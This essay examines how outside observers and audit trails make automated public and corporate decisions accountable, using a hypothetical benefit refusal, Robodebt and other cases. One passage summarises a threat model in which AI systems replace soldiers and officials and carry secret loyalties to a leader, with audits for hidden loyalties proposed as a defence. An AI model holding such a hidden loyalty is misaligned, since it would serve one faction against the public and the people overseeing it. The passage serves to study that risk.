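# Independent observers and audit trails as conditions for accountable automated decisions

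## Accountability, observers and records

Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can respond. Ministers owe it to parliaments, public agencies to courts and audit offices, and doctors to their professional bodies. A growing literature examines how it applies to automated decisions, meaning decisions that software makes, or shapes so strongly that the human who signs them adds little. This includes much software that officially only advises. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) do not limit the subject to full automation, because a program that only calculates risk scores for criminal courts may deserve more attention than one that translates company news with no human involved.

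In a hypothetical case, a household applies for a welfare benefit. The agency's software, which a private supplier wrote, compares the income on the form with a figure from the tax office and marks the claim ineligible because the two differ. A caseworker with a long queue approves the result, and the household gets a letter refusing the benefit. The household suspects that the tax figure includes wages from a job that ended months ago, but the letter mentions neither the tax figure nor the software.

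The household, or someone acting for it, first has to find out what happened. A good record might help, and so might a third-party observer, meaning someone outside both the agency and its supplier who can see the decision or evidence of it.

### Actor and forum

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) traces it to 1085, when William I required the landholders of England to report what they owned. Today it is the authorities who must give an account. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complains that people now use the word for almost anything good in government, and that in this loose sense nobody can establish whether a given official is accountable.

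His own definition treats accountability narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify what it did. The forum, which might be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a superior or a journalist, can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may then face consequences. The process usually has three stages: the actor informs the forum, the two sides debate, and the forum judges.

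Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences, or whether reporting and debating are enough. Bovens includes them because he thinks the possibility of consequences, even if nobody ever imposes any, distinguishes being held to account from giving out information voluntarily. But he avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, often has no power to punish anyone and still gets people redress. Consequences can also be informal, such as having to answer in front of television cameras.

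Transparency alone does not meet this definition. If the benefits agency publishes its eligibility rules on a website, a court may find them very useful, but the agency has not accounted to anyone until a particular forum examines its conduct.

When the agency refuses the household, an appeal tribunal clearly counts as a forum, but it is harder to say whether the household does. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) holds that being harmed by someone's blameworthy action is almost always enough to make a person a member of the forum, with the right to demand explanations. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) instead adds a third role to Bovens's two, placing alongside the actor and the regulator a public that often has to go through the courts to have any influence. This second account seems closer to the household's position, because the household can ask any questions it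 likes but cannot change the decision. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) treats contesting a decision as a bid for accountability, which the decider may grant, negotiate down, deflect or refuse.

Identifying the actor can also be difficult. Bovens discusses "the problem of many hands", in which so many people handle a decision that outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. In the household's case, these people include the officials who wrote the eligibility rule, the supplier who turned it into code, the tax office, the manager who approved the software, and the caseworker. A forum can avoid this difficulty by holding the whole organisation or its head responsible. To judge each person by their own contribution, which Bovens considers morally better, it needs to know what each of them did.

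Observation matters at the informing stage, where the forum starts with the actor's own account. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* describes accountability as happening mostly after the fact, although a forum can sometimes watch the conduct as it unfolds, and treats establishing facts as part of the work. A tribunal that has only the agency's word can question the agency severely and still not learn what happened. An observer, or a record that the agency did not create for the inquiry, gives the tribunal something to compare with the agency's account.

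One body can act as the observer while another imposes the consequences. Bovens points out that most audit offices and ombudsmen have little power to make an agency comply, and draw their influence from reporting to a minister or parliament that has that power. He calls this diagonal accountability.

### Log, audit trail, explanation, audit, attestation

These five words name different things, although writers on automated decisions often use them interchangeably. An institution can have any one of the five without the others.

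A log is a record of events that a system writes automatically as it runs. For the household's claim, it might show the time the form arrived, the time of the income check, the result "mismatch", and the change of status to "ineligible". Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016), in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, use a cleaning robot to explain the limits of such a record. Its owner leaves it alone in a room with a vase and returns an hour later to find the vase broken. The robot's log shows that its bumper hit something. Collisions with walls normally come about 30 seconds apart, or 5 seconds apart when the robot is turning, and this one came after 15, so it probably hit something unexpected. That could be the vase, or a cat that took fright and knocked the vase over. The owner might know which if the log had included the robot's position every few seconds. It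 didn't, because developers and administrators usually decide what goes into a log, and they have their own purposes in mind. Outside observers have weaknesses too. A person watching the room may lie, someone may tamper with the video, and both the person and the camera may miss a slight earthquake.

An audit trail is a time-ordered record that links a decision to its inputs, to the rules or model version behind it and to the people who authorised it, so that someone else can reconstruct it. The glossary of the US standards agency NIST gives several definitions, and the most useful for a disputed decision requires enough information to reconstruct a sequence of events from start to result. Another covers only who used a system and what they did there, which hardly distinguishes an audit trail from a log. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in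 Large Language Models*, want the trail to include human decisions, such as approvals and waivers, and the reasons for them, as well as technical events. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish records *from* a system, which show how it actually ran, from records *about* it, such as risk assessments and training manuals, which often show how it was supposed to run. Logs are records from a system, and an audit trail has to link them to the records about it.

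An explanation gives reasons, such as "Your income is above the limit", which may be true, false, or true but irrelevant. It can also be honest and still inadequate. Loi and Spielkamp describe a public servant who uses software to rank job applicants. She truthfully explains that she had little time and that the tool looked fair and accurate. Because of poor training, she doesn't know that the tool is unsuitable for that particular post. Loi and Spielkamp conclude that no reasonable person should accept her answer, even though it is sincere. The caseworker who approved the refusal could be in the same position.

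The international standards body ISO, in *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process that gathers objective evidence and measures it against set criteria. Without criteria, an auditor can only report impressions. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) holds that an examiner can assess a system against a standard even if the system is neither transparent nor explainable, provided that the documents, logs and access are available. An audit doesn't necessarily help any one person. Auditors might test a thousand refusals against the benefit regulations and find an acceptable error rate without opening a particular household's file.

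An attestation is an independent examiner's conclusion on whether another party's claim is true, judged against stated criteria. It requires a definite claim to examine. Accountants call the examination that produces it an assurance engagement. According to the Australian standard, excerpted in APESB's *Extract of Standard on Assurance Engagements ASAE 3000* (2014), the purpose of such an engagement is to raise the confidence of people other than the party responsible for the matter. The meaning of "attestation" also varies. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary standard, *Conformity assessment* (2020), an organisation can attest to its own conformity, which is called "declaration", while an outsider's attestation is called "certification". Remote attestation is a separate concept, in which a computer chip signs a statement about which software it is running.

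### Three kinds of audit

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself, as the benefits agency would if its internal audit team reviewed it. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organisation examines it, typically a customer checking a supplier. The agency would carry out one if it inspected the company that sold it the software. In a third-party audit, the examiner is independent, such as a certification body or a government authority. An inspection of the agency by a national audit office would be a third-party audit.

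Sources differ on which audits count as first-, second- or third-party. If the agency pays a consultant to examine the software, ISO would call the audit first-party because the consultant works on the agency's behalf, and ISO/IEC agrees as long as the agency controls the work. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people who audit AI systems, classes an audit by a contractor as second-party. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) treats a human-rights assessment that Facebook engaged a non-profit organisation to carry out as third-party, but notes that an examiner whom the company pays may not count as external at all. ISO classes regulators as third-party, but ISO/IEC lists those that protect consumers among its second-party examples, reasoning that they represent the users.

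Journalists are the hardest observers to classify. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, analysed a commercial system that scores defendants on how likely they are to reoffend, and showed that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. *Who Audits the Auditors?* cites this as a leading example of a third-party audit. Raji and colleagues value such work highly but note that by convention it isn't an audit. They advise looking at how the work was arranged rather than what it is called, which seems right. A household told that "the system has passed an independent audit" has good reason to ask who chose the examiner, who paid, and who could read the report.

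### What the household would need

To contest the refusal, the household or its adviser would need at least the following.

- Notice that the agency has decided, and that software had a part in it. Nothing else on the list gets started without this. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends that the operators of such systems have to notify the people subject to them.
- The inputs: the income on the form, the tax office's figure, and the period each one covers. The household may be the only party able to see that the wages came from a job that has ended.
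- The rule or model version in force on the day. Agencies amend rules and suppliers update software, so running the claim again under this month's version may reveal little about last month's refusal.
- The authorising person. This means the caseworker who approved the refusal, and also whoever approved the software for this use.
- A body to appeal to, with the power to question the agency and change the result.

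The middle three items depend on records that agencies may not have. Ojewale and colleagues write that when something goes wrong, organisations often cannot reconstruct which version of a system was running, which data influenced it or who approved its release. They imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's own investigators have to work out what happened from configuration files, developers' tracking tools and email threads, and an outsider would start with less information than they have.

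Accountability also requires that somebody be able to read the records. Chappidi and colleagues ask that records suit the forum that will use them, which includes being understandable to it. A raw log might satisfy a regulator's engineers but be meaningless to the household or the tribunal.

The right to ask can also cover too few of the people involved. Loi and Spielkamp worry about arrangements in which the public may question the official who used the software but not the managers who imposed it or the company that designed it. The household would then have to rely on the official, who knows the least of the three.

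### Where the views divide

Automation can both hide and expose how decisions are made. When a caseworker worked out a claim by hand, the household could ask them how they reached the figure, though the caseworker might have forgotten or might make up a tidier reason. With software, the household may find nobody who knows. But an examiner who has the right version of the software and the right inputs may be able to run the decision again, which nobody can do with a caseworker.

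Another dispute is whether outsiders without a source of their own can ever be confident that the decider's records are complete. The agency writes the log, stores it, and hands it over when the tribunal asks. A tamper-evident log is built so that later changes or deletions can be detected, but this does not help with events that were never logged. Kacianka and colleagues therefore ask for completeness as a separate property, meaning that everything that should be in the record is in it.

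Audits also differ in access level, or how much an examiner may see. At the lowest level, the examiner sees only the outputs, in this case the list of who got the benefit and who didn't. At the highest, the examiner also has access to the model's internals, the logs, the documents and the staff. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires formal access to the system for its audits, which would exclude many of the outside studies that have embarrassed companies and governments.

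Whether observation changes conduct, and in which direction, is also unsettled. Bovens expects many officials to anticipate a forum's negative judgment and adjust their policies in advance. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about record-keeping for algorithmic systems and found evidence of employees resisting the practices imposed on them. A caseworker who knows that an auditor will read the file might check the tax figure more carefully, or might only be more careful about what they record.

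## The view that automation removes the people and traces outsiders relied on

An official who handles a claim may remember it, question it or tell somebody about it later. According to this view, accountability has depended on such people more than people realized, because a tribunal or a journalist could usually find one of them. Once software takes over their work, designers make the important choices earlier, when they write the rules, and few people outside the design team see those choices being made.

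### From the counter to the design office

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, followed this change through two Dutch public services. In the first, which awarded student grants, officials once judged each applicant personally. They rang students to ask how they were doing, or asked the dean. They had wide discretion and sometimes used it badly. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for their own education. A girl might get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The main check was that superiors had to sign the decisions.

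The first computers, introduced in the mid-1960s, stored information and printed decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, so the computers' share of the work kept growing. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each student grant, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposed decision. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer did the rest. A person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

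Speeding fines changed in the same way, but faster. Until 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider why the driver was speeding. After that a camera photographed the number plate and a central agency sent out the fine, usually without any human judgment. The new law also stopped prosecutors from reducing a fine when the driver showed that a traffic sign had been missing. At first the agency didn't print its telephone number on the penalty notice.

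Bovens and Zouridis call the old kind of office a street-level bureaucracy. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle each case, but a computer largely determines the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, nobody handles individual cases unless someone complains. The caseworkers' discretion passes to the people who turn the statute into decision trees and decide, for example, what counts as income.

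The traditional checks don't work very well on these designers. A superior's signature, a lawyer's review before the letter goes out and an appeal afterwards each apply to a single case, while a designer's reading of the law applies to everyone at once and may not appear in any case file. It can still come to light once someone takes the matter to court. The designers of the student finance system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in their own way, and an administrative court rejected the interpretation.

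Both authors thought computers had almost perfected the application of the law, since a program isn't influenced by details such as who came by car. But they worried that nobody had openly debated the change and that it was unclear who checked the designers. They wanted parliaments or audit offices to review how agencies translate laws into software, and agencies to put their decision trees online. The view is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require the old decisions to have been good. Automation can make decisions fairer on average and still leave fewer people who can explain how an unfair one came about.

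### One refusal in two offices

The household's benefit claim failed because the tax office's figure included wages from a job that had ended. The table follows that claim through two imaginary offices, one using paper and the other software.

| Step | Paper office: who sees it | What it leaves | Automated office: who sees it | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim arrives | Counter clerk | Date stamp, receipt | Nobody | Log entry |
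| Income check | Caseworker; payroll clerk at the old employer | Letter to the employer, and the reply | Nobody | Log entry, "mismatch" |
| Doubt about the dates | Colleague at the next desk | Perhaps a file note | No such step | Nothing |
| Decision | Caseworker, supervisor | Memo with two signatures | Caseworker with a long queue | A click, with a user name and time |
| Legal check | In-house lawyer | Initials, or a query in the margin | No such step | Nothing |
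| Refusal letter | Typist | Copy on file | Nobody | Standard letter |
| Household complains | Counter clerk | Note of the visit | Help-desk worker who can't see the calculation | Ticket number |

Seven people see some part of the claim in the paper office, and two in the automated one. Most of the seven would forget it within a month, and none of them is there to protect the household. The payroll clerk is the important one because she doesn't work for the agency, she knows when the job ended, and her employer has its own copy of the correspondence. The paper office had no easy way to check someone's income without asking a person like her, so it unintentionally created an outside witness. The automated office uses software to compare two numbers, so it doesn't have to ask anyone.

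The automated office has other witnesses, including the official who wrote the rule, the programmers and the testers. The table omits them because they never see the claim. They may understand the rule better than any caseworker did, but they don't know that it has gone wrong for this household, which can tell that something is wrong but has never seen the rule. A good log might close that gap, and some writers even argue that software is easier to examine than people are, but a person would still have to take the problem to a newspaper.

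### Counting witnesses

A small calculation shows why the number of insiders might matter. Its figures are invented. Suppose that an office does something wrong, that *n* insiders know about it, and that each would independently report it to an outsider with probability *p*. One insider stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. So:

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

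If each insider's chance of speaking up, *p*, is 2%, the chance of at least one report is about 87% with 100 insiders and about 10% with 5, even though the five are no less honest. Each of the five would need about a one-in-three chance of speaking up to match the hundred.

This calculation assumes that insiders decide independently whether to report, but people in one office share a boss, a pension scheme and some idea of what happened to the last person who complained. Suppose that in half of all offices everyone is too frightened to report, and that in the other half each insider reports with probability 4%, which keeps the average at 2%. The chance that at least one of 100 insiders reports then drops from 87% to about 49%, while for 5 insiders it drops only from 10% to 9%. If either everyone in an office reports or nobody does, with the same 2% average, the chance is 2% however many insiders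 there are.

In a large group, each member may also assume somebody else will report the problem. If this cut each person's probability of reporting to 0.1%, an office of a hundred would be no more likely to produce a report than five people at 2% each. The formula also counts only insiders who know about the problem. A hundred caseworkers who each see a few odd files may be less useful than one engineer who sees the pattern. More witnesses probably help, but the real difference is likely to be much smaller than the gap between 87% and 10%.

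Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a related argument about political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing a state has so far required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems become able to do their jobs, a leader could replace them with systems loyal only to the leader. They also consider the possibility that builders give systems secret loyalties, or that a small group keeps the most capable systems to itself. They recommend rules against such misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and giving several parties access to the most capable systems, which would restore some of the outside observers.

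That argument concerns refusal more than reporting. One soldier who refuses an order can usually be replaced, but a single clerk who copies the right document may be enough to expose wrongdoing. An institution would therefore have to lose more staff before no witnesses were left than before its staff lost the power to refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* is also a forecast about systems that can do most of an institution's work, so it offers no evidence about what happened in benefit offices.

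The probability *p* can change as well as *n*. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a Transformer article by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, argues that outsiders could probably learn only from insiders whether AI companies keep their voluntary safety promises. Almost all of those whistleblowers had first tried an official channel and failed. In July 2024, insiders at OpenAI complained that its confidentiality agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with a regulator. The company denied ever barring such reports and published its whistleblowing policy that October. The policy routes complaints through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company.

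California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, has since widened whistleblower protection for their staff, but the financial incentive to report may be weakening. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in larger cases. Its awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, according to *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise.

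### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sought to recover supposed welfare overpayments, is an unusually well-documented case of an agency replacing staff checks with software. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government. Its overview, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes what the Department of Human Services did before and after the change.

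Previously, the department compared what people on benefits had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. It selected the files with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment, about 20,000 a year. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the person. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer required the employer to say more exactly what it had paid, which involved a payroll clerk, as in the paper office.

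Under Robodebt, the tax office's income figure was enough to start a case, and the person had to disprove it online. If they didn't, the software spread the income evenly over whatever period the employer had given, often the whole year. In a hypothetical case, someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year and lives on benefits for the other half. Their tax record shows A$13,000, which comes to A$500 a fortnight when spread over 26 fortnights. The software therefore finds A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight when the person truthfully declared none. The method was also unlawful, because Australian law based the benefit on what people actually earned in each fortnight.

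In September 2016 the department expanded from a limited release with around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, roughly fifty times the old rate of review. Its staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people online. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion.

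IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission as calling the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. That seems right, at least for the incorrect debts, because a compliance officer who rang the employer would have caught many of them.

But Robodebt's errors became public within about three months of its full launch. By then, newspapers and social media were full of accounts from people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the national council of welfare organisations had written to the minister to explain what averaging did. A mistake in a rule can affect a hundred thousand people, some of whom will talk to a reporter, whereas a household harmed by one caseworker's mistake may never learn that anyone else had the same trouble. Automation removed witnesses from inside the office and created far more outside it, although each of these could see only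 a letter that didn't show the calculation.

Insiders also raised concerns. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) reports that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, had reservations that same year about putting the proposal forward without testing. In early 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department to say that it was raising debts that didn't exist. "We should not be the ones stealing from our customers," she said, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. Nobody acted on her warning, and The Canberra Times' *Robodebt hero Colleen Taylor fears victims will be forgotten* reports that she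 resigned that July. Robodebt had several internal reports, more than the one required in the illustration, and the government still kept averaging until November 2019.

Officials also concealed information without the help of software. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in 2017, senior officials gave a false explanation to dismiss the 2014 legal advice, and the Ombudsman then reported that the business rules reflected the law. Ministers used that report against every critic. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission didn't refer her for prosecution because her key admissions wouldn't be admissible in a criminal court.

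Some people appealed to a tribunal and won on the ground that an average can't prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish those first-level decisions, so the department could correct the individual case and ignore the reasoning. The next person to appeal couldn't find out that someone had already won the same argument.

In the 2015 trials, staff ran a version of the scheme by hand and still relied on the tax figure to raise a debt when nobody replied. Having staff involved made little difference once their instructions no longer included asking the employer. Automation therefore explains much of Robodebt's scale and many of its errors, but much less of why the scheme lasted. The Royal Commission recommended that agencies tell people when they automate decisions and open their business rules to independent experts. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member and early critic of averaging, thinks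 the reforms that followed protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes, as he writes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

### Reviewers who stay

Agencies and companies often answer this view by keeping a person in the process. A lawsuit over American health insurance suggests that this can make little difference. NaviHealth, a company in the UnitedHealth group, used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Families sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the insurer cut off payment based on these estimates, against the judgment of the patients' own doctors.

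Casey Ross and Bob Herman, in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023), reported in the health news outlet STAT that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the program's estimate, and later within 1%. The company says the program is only a guide and doesn't decide coverage. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those based on the insurance contract go ahead, without ruling on whether the allegations were true.

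If the reporting is accurate, the reviewers were still in place but were no longer much use as witnesses. A reviewer who thinks a patient needs another ten days, and knows that her manager will count them against her, may write down the program's figure. An outsider who later compares her decisions with the estimates will find that they agree, but can't tell from the file whether the estimates were good or she gave up.

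Bovens and Zouridis found a similar problem in earlier research on Dutch officials using expert systems. Most errors occurred where the program covered only part of the decision and the officials trusted it too much. They suggested in a footnote that the half-automated office might be the worst of their three types. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, adds that a reviewer at the end of the process can't see the objectives and trade-offs that designers fixed at the start. Logothetis, in *AI risks turning organizations into self-serving organisms if humans removed*, describes a theoretical study arguing that organisations that hand over the work of interpreting information may stop recognising automation errors at all. The study doesn't measure how often this happens.

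### Asking for the records

Outsiders can still request records after automation has removed the people they relied on. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent 42 public-records requests to agencies in 23 American states, asking about six programs that predict things such as the risk to a child or where crime will occur. They wanted to know what policy judgments the programs contained and how well they worked.

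Only Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave Brauneis and Goodman both the full list of factors with their weights and a substantial account of how its program was developed. Some agencies and suppliers claimed trade secrecy, but Brauneis and Goodman concluded that missing records were a bigger obstacle. Often the agency had never written down what it wanted the program to do or how it had tested it, and had never got the information from the supplier, so it had no document to release under a records law.

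*Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (2024), a study of records about licence-plate readers, gunshot detectors and similar city technology, found that officials regularly use legal exemptions to withhold information, even in states that define public records broadly.

These results show that outsiders learn very little about government software by asking, but not that they learn less than they used to, because nobody sent the same 42 requests about decisions officials made by hand. A caseworker's private reasons for refusing a grant in 1960 weren't in any file either.

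Social media gives a clearer case of outsiders losing something they once had. On a large platform, software chooses what each person sees, so there is no common front page to inspect and no editor to question. For years researchers and journalists followed public posts on Facebook and Instagram with CrowdTangle, a monitoring tool that Meta owned and could shut down. Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) records that the company closed the tool on 14 August 2024. Ortutay (2024), in *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election*, reported that it did so despite pleas from the people who used it.

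Meta's replacement for CrowdTangle is the Content Library. heise online's *Final end* notes that research teams can apply to use it, but that most media companies won't qualify because they aren't non-profit. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* describes a May 2024 survey, with 36 responses from 34 organisations, which found that the closure would have a widespread impact. The sample is small, and the respondents had good reason to be annoyed about the closure.

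The European Union has responded by making access a legal duty. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, covers platforms and search engines that reach at least about a tenth of the EU's population. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain its two main routes in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Since 2023, qualifying researchers have been able to ask a platform directly for data already public on its site. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply through a national regulator for non-public data.

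The first route has led to a legal dispute with X, formerly Twitter. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that, according to the European Commission's findings, X accepted only 4.7% of researchers' requests. In December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million. *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) puts the part of the fine for researchers' data access at €40 million. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to let the non-profit Democracy Reporting International use its public data to study risks before the Hungarian elections.

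X has since promised to do better, and in July the Commission accepted its plans, which include free access for eligible researchers. At the end of that month, Samuel (2026) was cautious about the plans in *X's Data Access Remedies*. A tracker of researchers' correspondence with the platforms listed no applicant whom X had given direct access.

The route to non-public data is newer and matters more here, because it could show what the software did as well as what users posted. Most of the big platforms have their European base in Ireland, so the Irish regulator handles most applications. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's note from 2026, said that the regulator hadn't yet ordered any company to hand over data and had reportedly rejected one application. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) records that the Commission extended the law's reach in August 2026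 by adding ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to its list of the largest services.

Even a successful applicant may get only part of the data. Stravato Emes cites studies in which the platforms' research tools left out about half of the content users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's main feed. Article 40 gives outsiders a right of access that CrowdTangle's users never had, but the company still prepares the data they see.

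### A supplier that couldn't see

The supplier of an AI model may also not know how it was used. During the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. American forces were using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. But he also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the school strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

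The cause is disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports, citing American officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Neither account establishes whether Claude had any part in selecting the school.

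Automation doesn't fully explain the silence about Minab. Armies kept their targeting secret long before they had AI, and a missile manufacturer doesn't usually know where its missiles land. Still, the people at Anthropic are among those best placed to recognise a mistake typical of their model, and without the records they can't say whether it made one. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

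## The view that automated decisions are easier to examine than human ones

Clerks and caseworkers often give unreliable accounts of their own decisions. An official who refuses a claim may lie about the reason, or may sincerely give one that had little to do with the refusal. An examiner can't learn much by giving the official the same file with one detail changed, because the official will remember the original. This test works better on software, which can process the file again as if for the first time.

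Under American discrimination law, a rejected applicant has to find out how and why an employer chose someone else. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that software should make this easier than it is with human decisions, provided that the law requires proper records. They concede that reading a program's code doesn't generally reveal what it will do, so someone has to run it to find out.

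This view assumes software made up of two programs. A "trainer" works through data on past cases and produces a "screener", which scores new applicants. People make the important choices before the trainer runs: which outcome it should predict, which information it may use, and which past cases it learns from. If a police force trains on arrests, the screener will favour applicants likely to make arrests over those likely to get on with the neighbourhood. Someone building a trainer has to choose a specific column of data as the outcome, which a court can ask to see, whereas a hiring manager can say they want "good workers" without defining the term.

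An examiner with the same data can also train a rival screener. If the rival is much more accurate, the firm may have built a bad screener, possibly on purpose. If the firm says that it predicts attendance because it values attendance, a lawyer can check whether its performance reviews ever mentioned attendance.

Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the four researchers behind this argument, has tested both people and software for racial bias. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) compares the work involved. For a study published in 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand faxed real employers fictitious résumés, half of which had distinctively Black names, and set up voicemail numbers for the replies. After months, they found that a white name raised callbacks by 50%, but they still couldn't tell which firms were at fault. Testing a health-care program was more like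 querying it about one patient after another, hundreds of thousands of times.

### What an agency would have to disclose

Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, argue that American agencies may lawfully base decisions on machine learning even when nobody can easily explain in words how it works. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what information the government holds and what it does, from "reasoned transparency", which requires the government to explain why it acted. Neither requires an agency to disclose everything.

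For an individual decision, such as a benefit refusal, they would have the agency state what the program predicts and what goal it optimises. The agency would also disclose the data it holds on the person, the program's error rate on test cases, and evidence that the program ran correctly.

On this view, critics who want a full account of a program's inner workings are asking for more than courts ask of people, since judges don't look into officials' minds. An inspector who fines a restaurant for storing food too warm, for example, has to show that the thermometer was accurate and properly used. Coglianese and Lai's *Assessing Automated Administration* also starts from the well-documented errors and biases of human officials.

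But satisfying a court can be quite easy. Coglianese and Lehr describe a case in which Alaska challenged a federal forecast that its beluga whales were heading for extinction. The judge upheld the forecast without asking anyone to replicate it or asking for the underlying data. An agency could meet that standard without any outsider running its software, so the legal argument supports the claim that automated decisions are easier to examine less than it first seems to.

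### Changing one thing at a time

The benefit refusal can show how a rerun works. Suppose an expert working for the tribunal has the agency's software and past files, and wants to know whether the software treats people born abroad worse than other people. The figures are invented.

1. She loads the version that was running on the day of the refusal and enters the household's original file. She should get the same refusal. If she doesn't, she has the wrong version or the wrong inputs.
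2. She changes the country of birth, leaves everything else alone, and runs the file again.
3. She repeats this for 10,000 past claims, running each one twice, once marked "born abroad" and once "born here".
4. She compares the two refusal rates.

In symbols, let *f*(*x*, *a*) be 1 if the software refuses a claim with country of birth *a* and other details *x*, and 0 if it doesn't. The effect of the field over *N* claims is:

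Effect = (1/*N*) × Σ [*f*(*xᵢ*, abroad) − *f*(*xᵢ*, here)]

If the software refuses 1,800 claims marked "born abroad" and 1,500 marked "born here", the effect is 3 percentage points. Differences in income or family size can't explain it, because she has compared each claim with itself. She should also count the claims whose outcome changes, which the average doesn't show. There might be 350 that fail only when marked "born abroad" and 50 that fail only when marked "born here". If the household's claim is among the 350, the software would have approved it had it been marked "born here".

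A result of zero would prove much less. The software may not use country of birth at all, so changing it would have no effect, but may use a postcode that has much the same effect. Kleinberg and colleagues warn about such proxies. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus add, in a 2020 article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that few aspects of something like ethnicity are as easy to alter as a name. Tests of this kind can therefore understate discrimination. Statistics Netherlands' *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making* describes a more ambitious method, which requires the outcome to stay the same when a person's background changes, but its results are only as reliable as its estimates of causal relations, which come from data and expert knowledge.

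Software is not always unfair when changing a person's gender changes its prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine managers who rate men sensibly and give every woman the lowest mark. A program that knows each worker's gender can learn to disregard the women's ratings. Changing "female" to "male" would then alter the prediction, even though knowing gender made the program fairer.

None of this addresses the household's complaint, which is about the tax figure. The expert could remove the old wages and rerun the claim. If it passes, those wages caused the refusal. But she can't find out when the job ended by running the software, so somebody still has to ask the employer.

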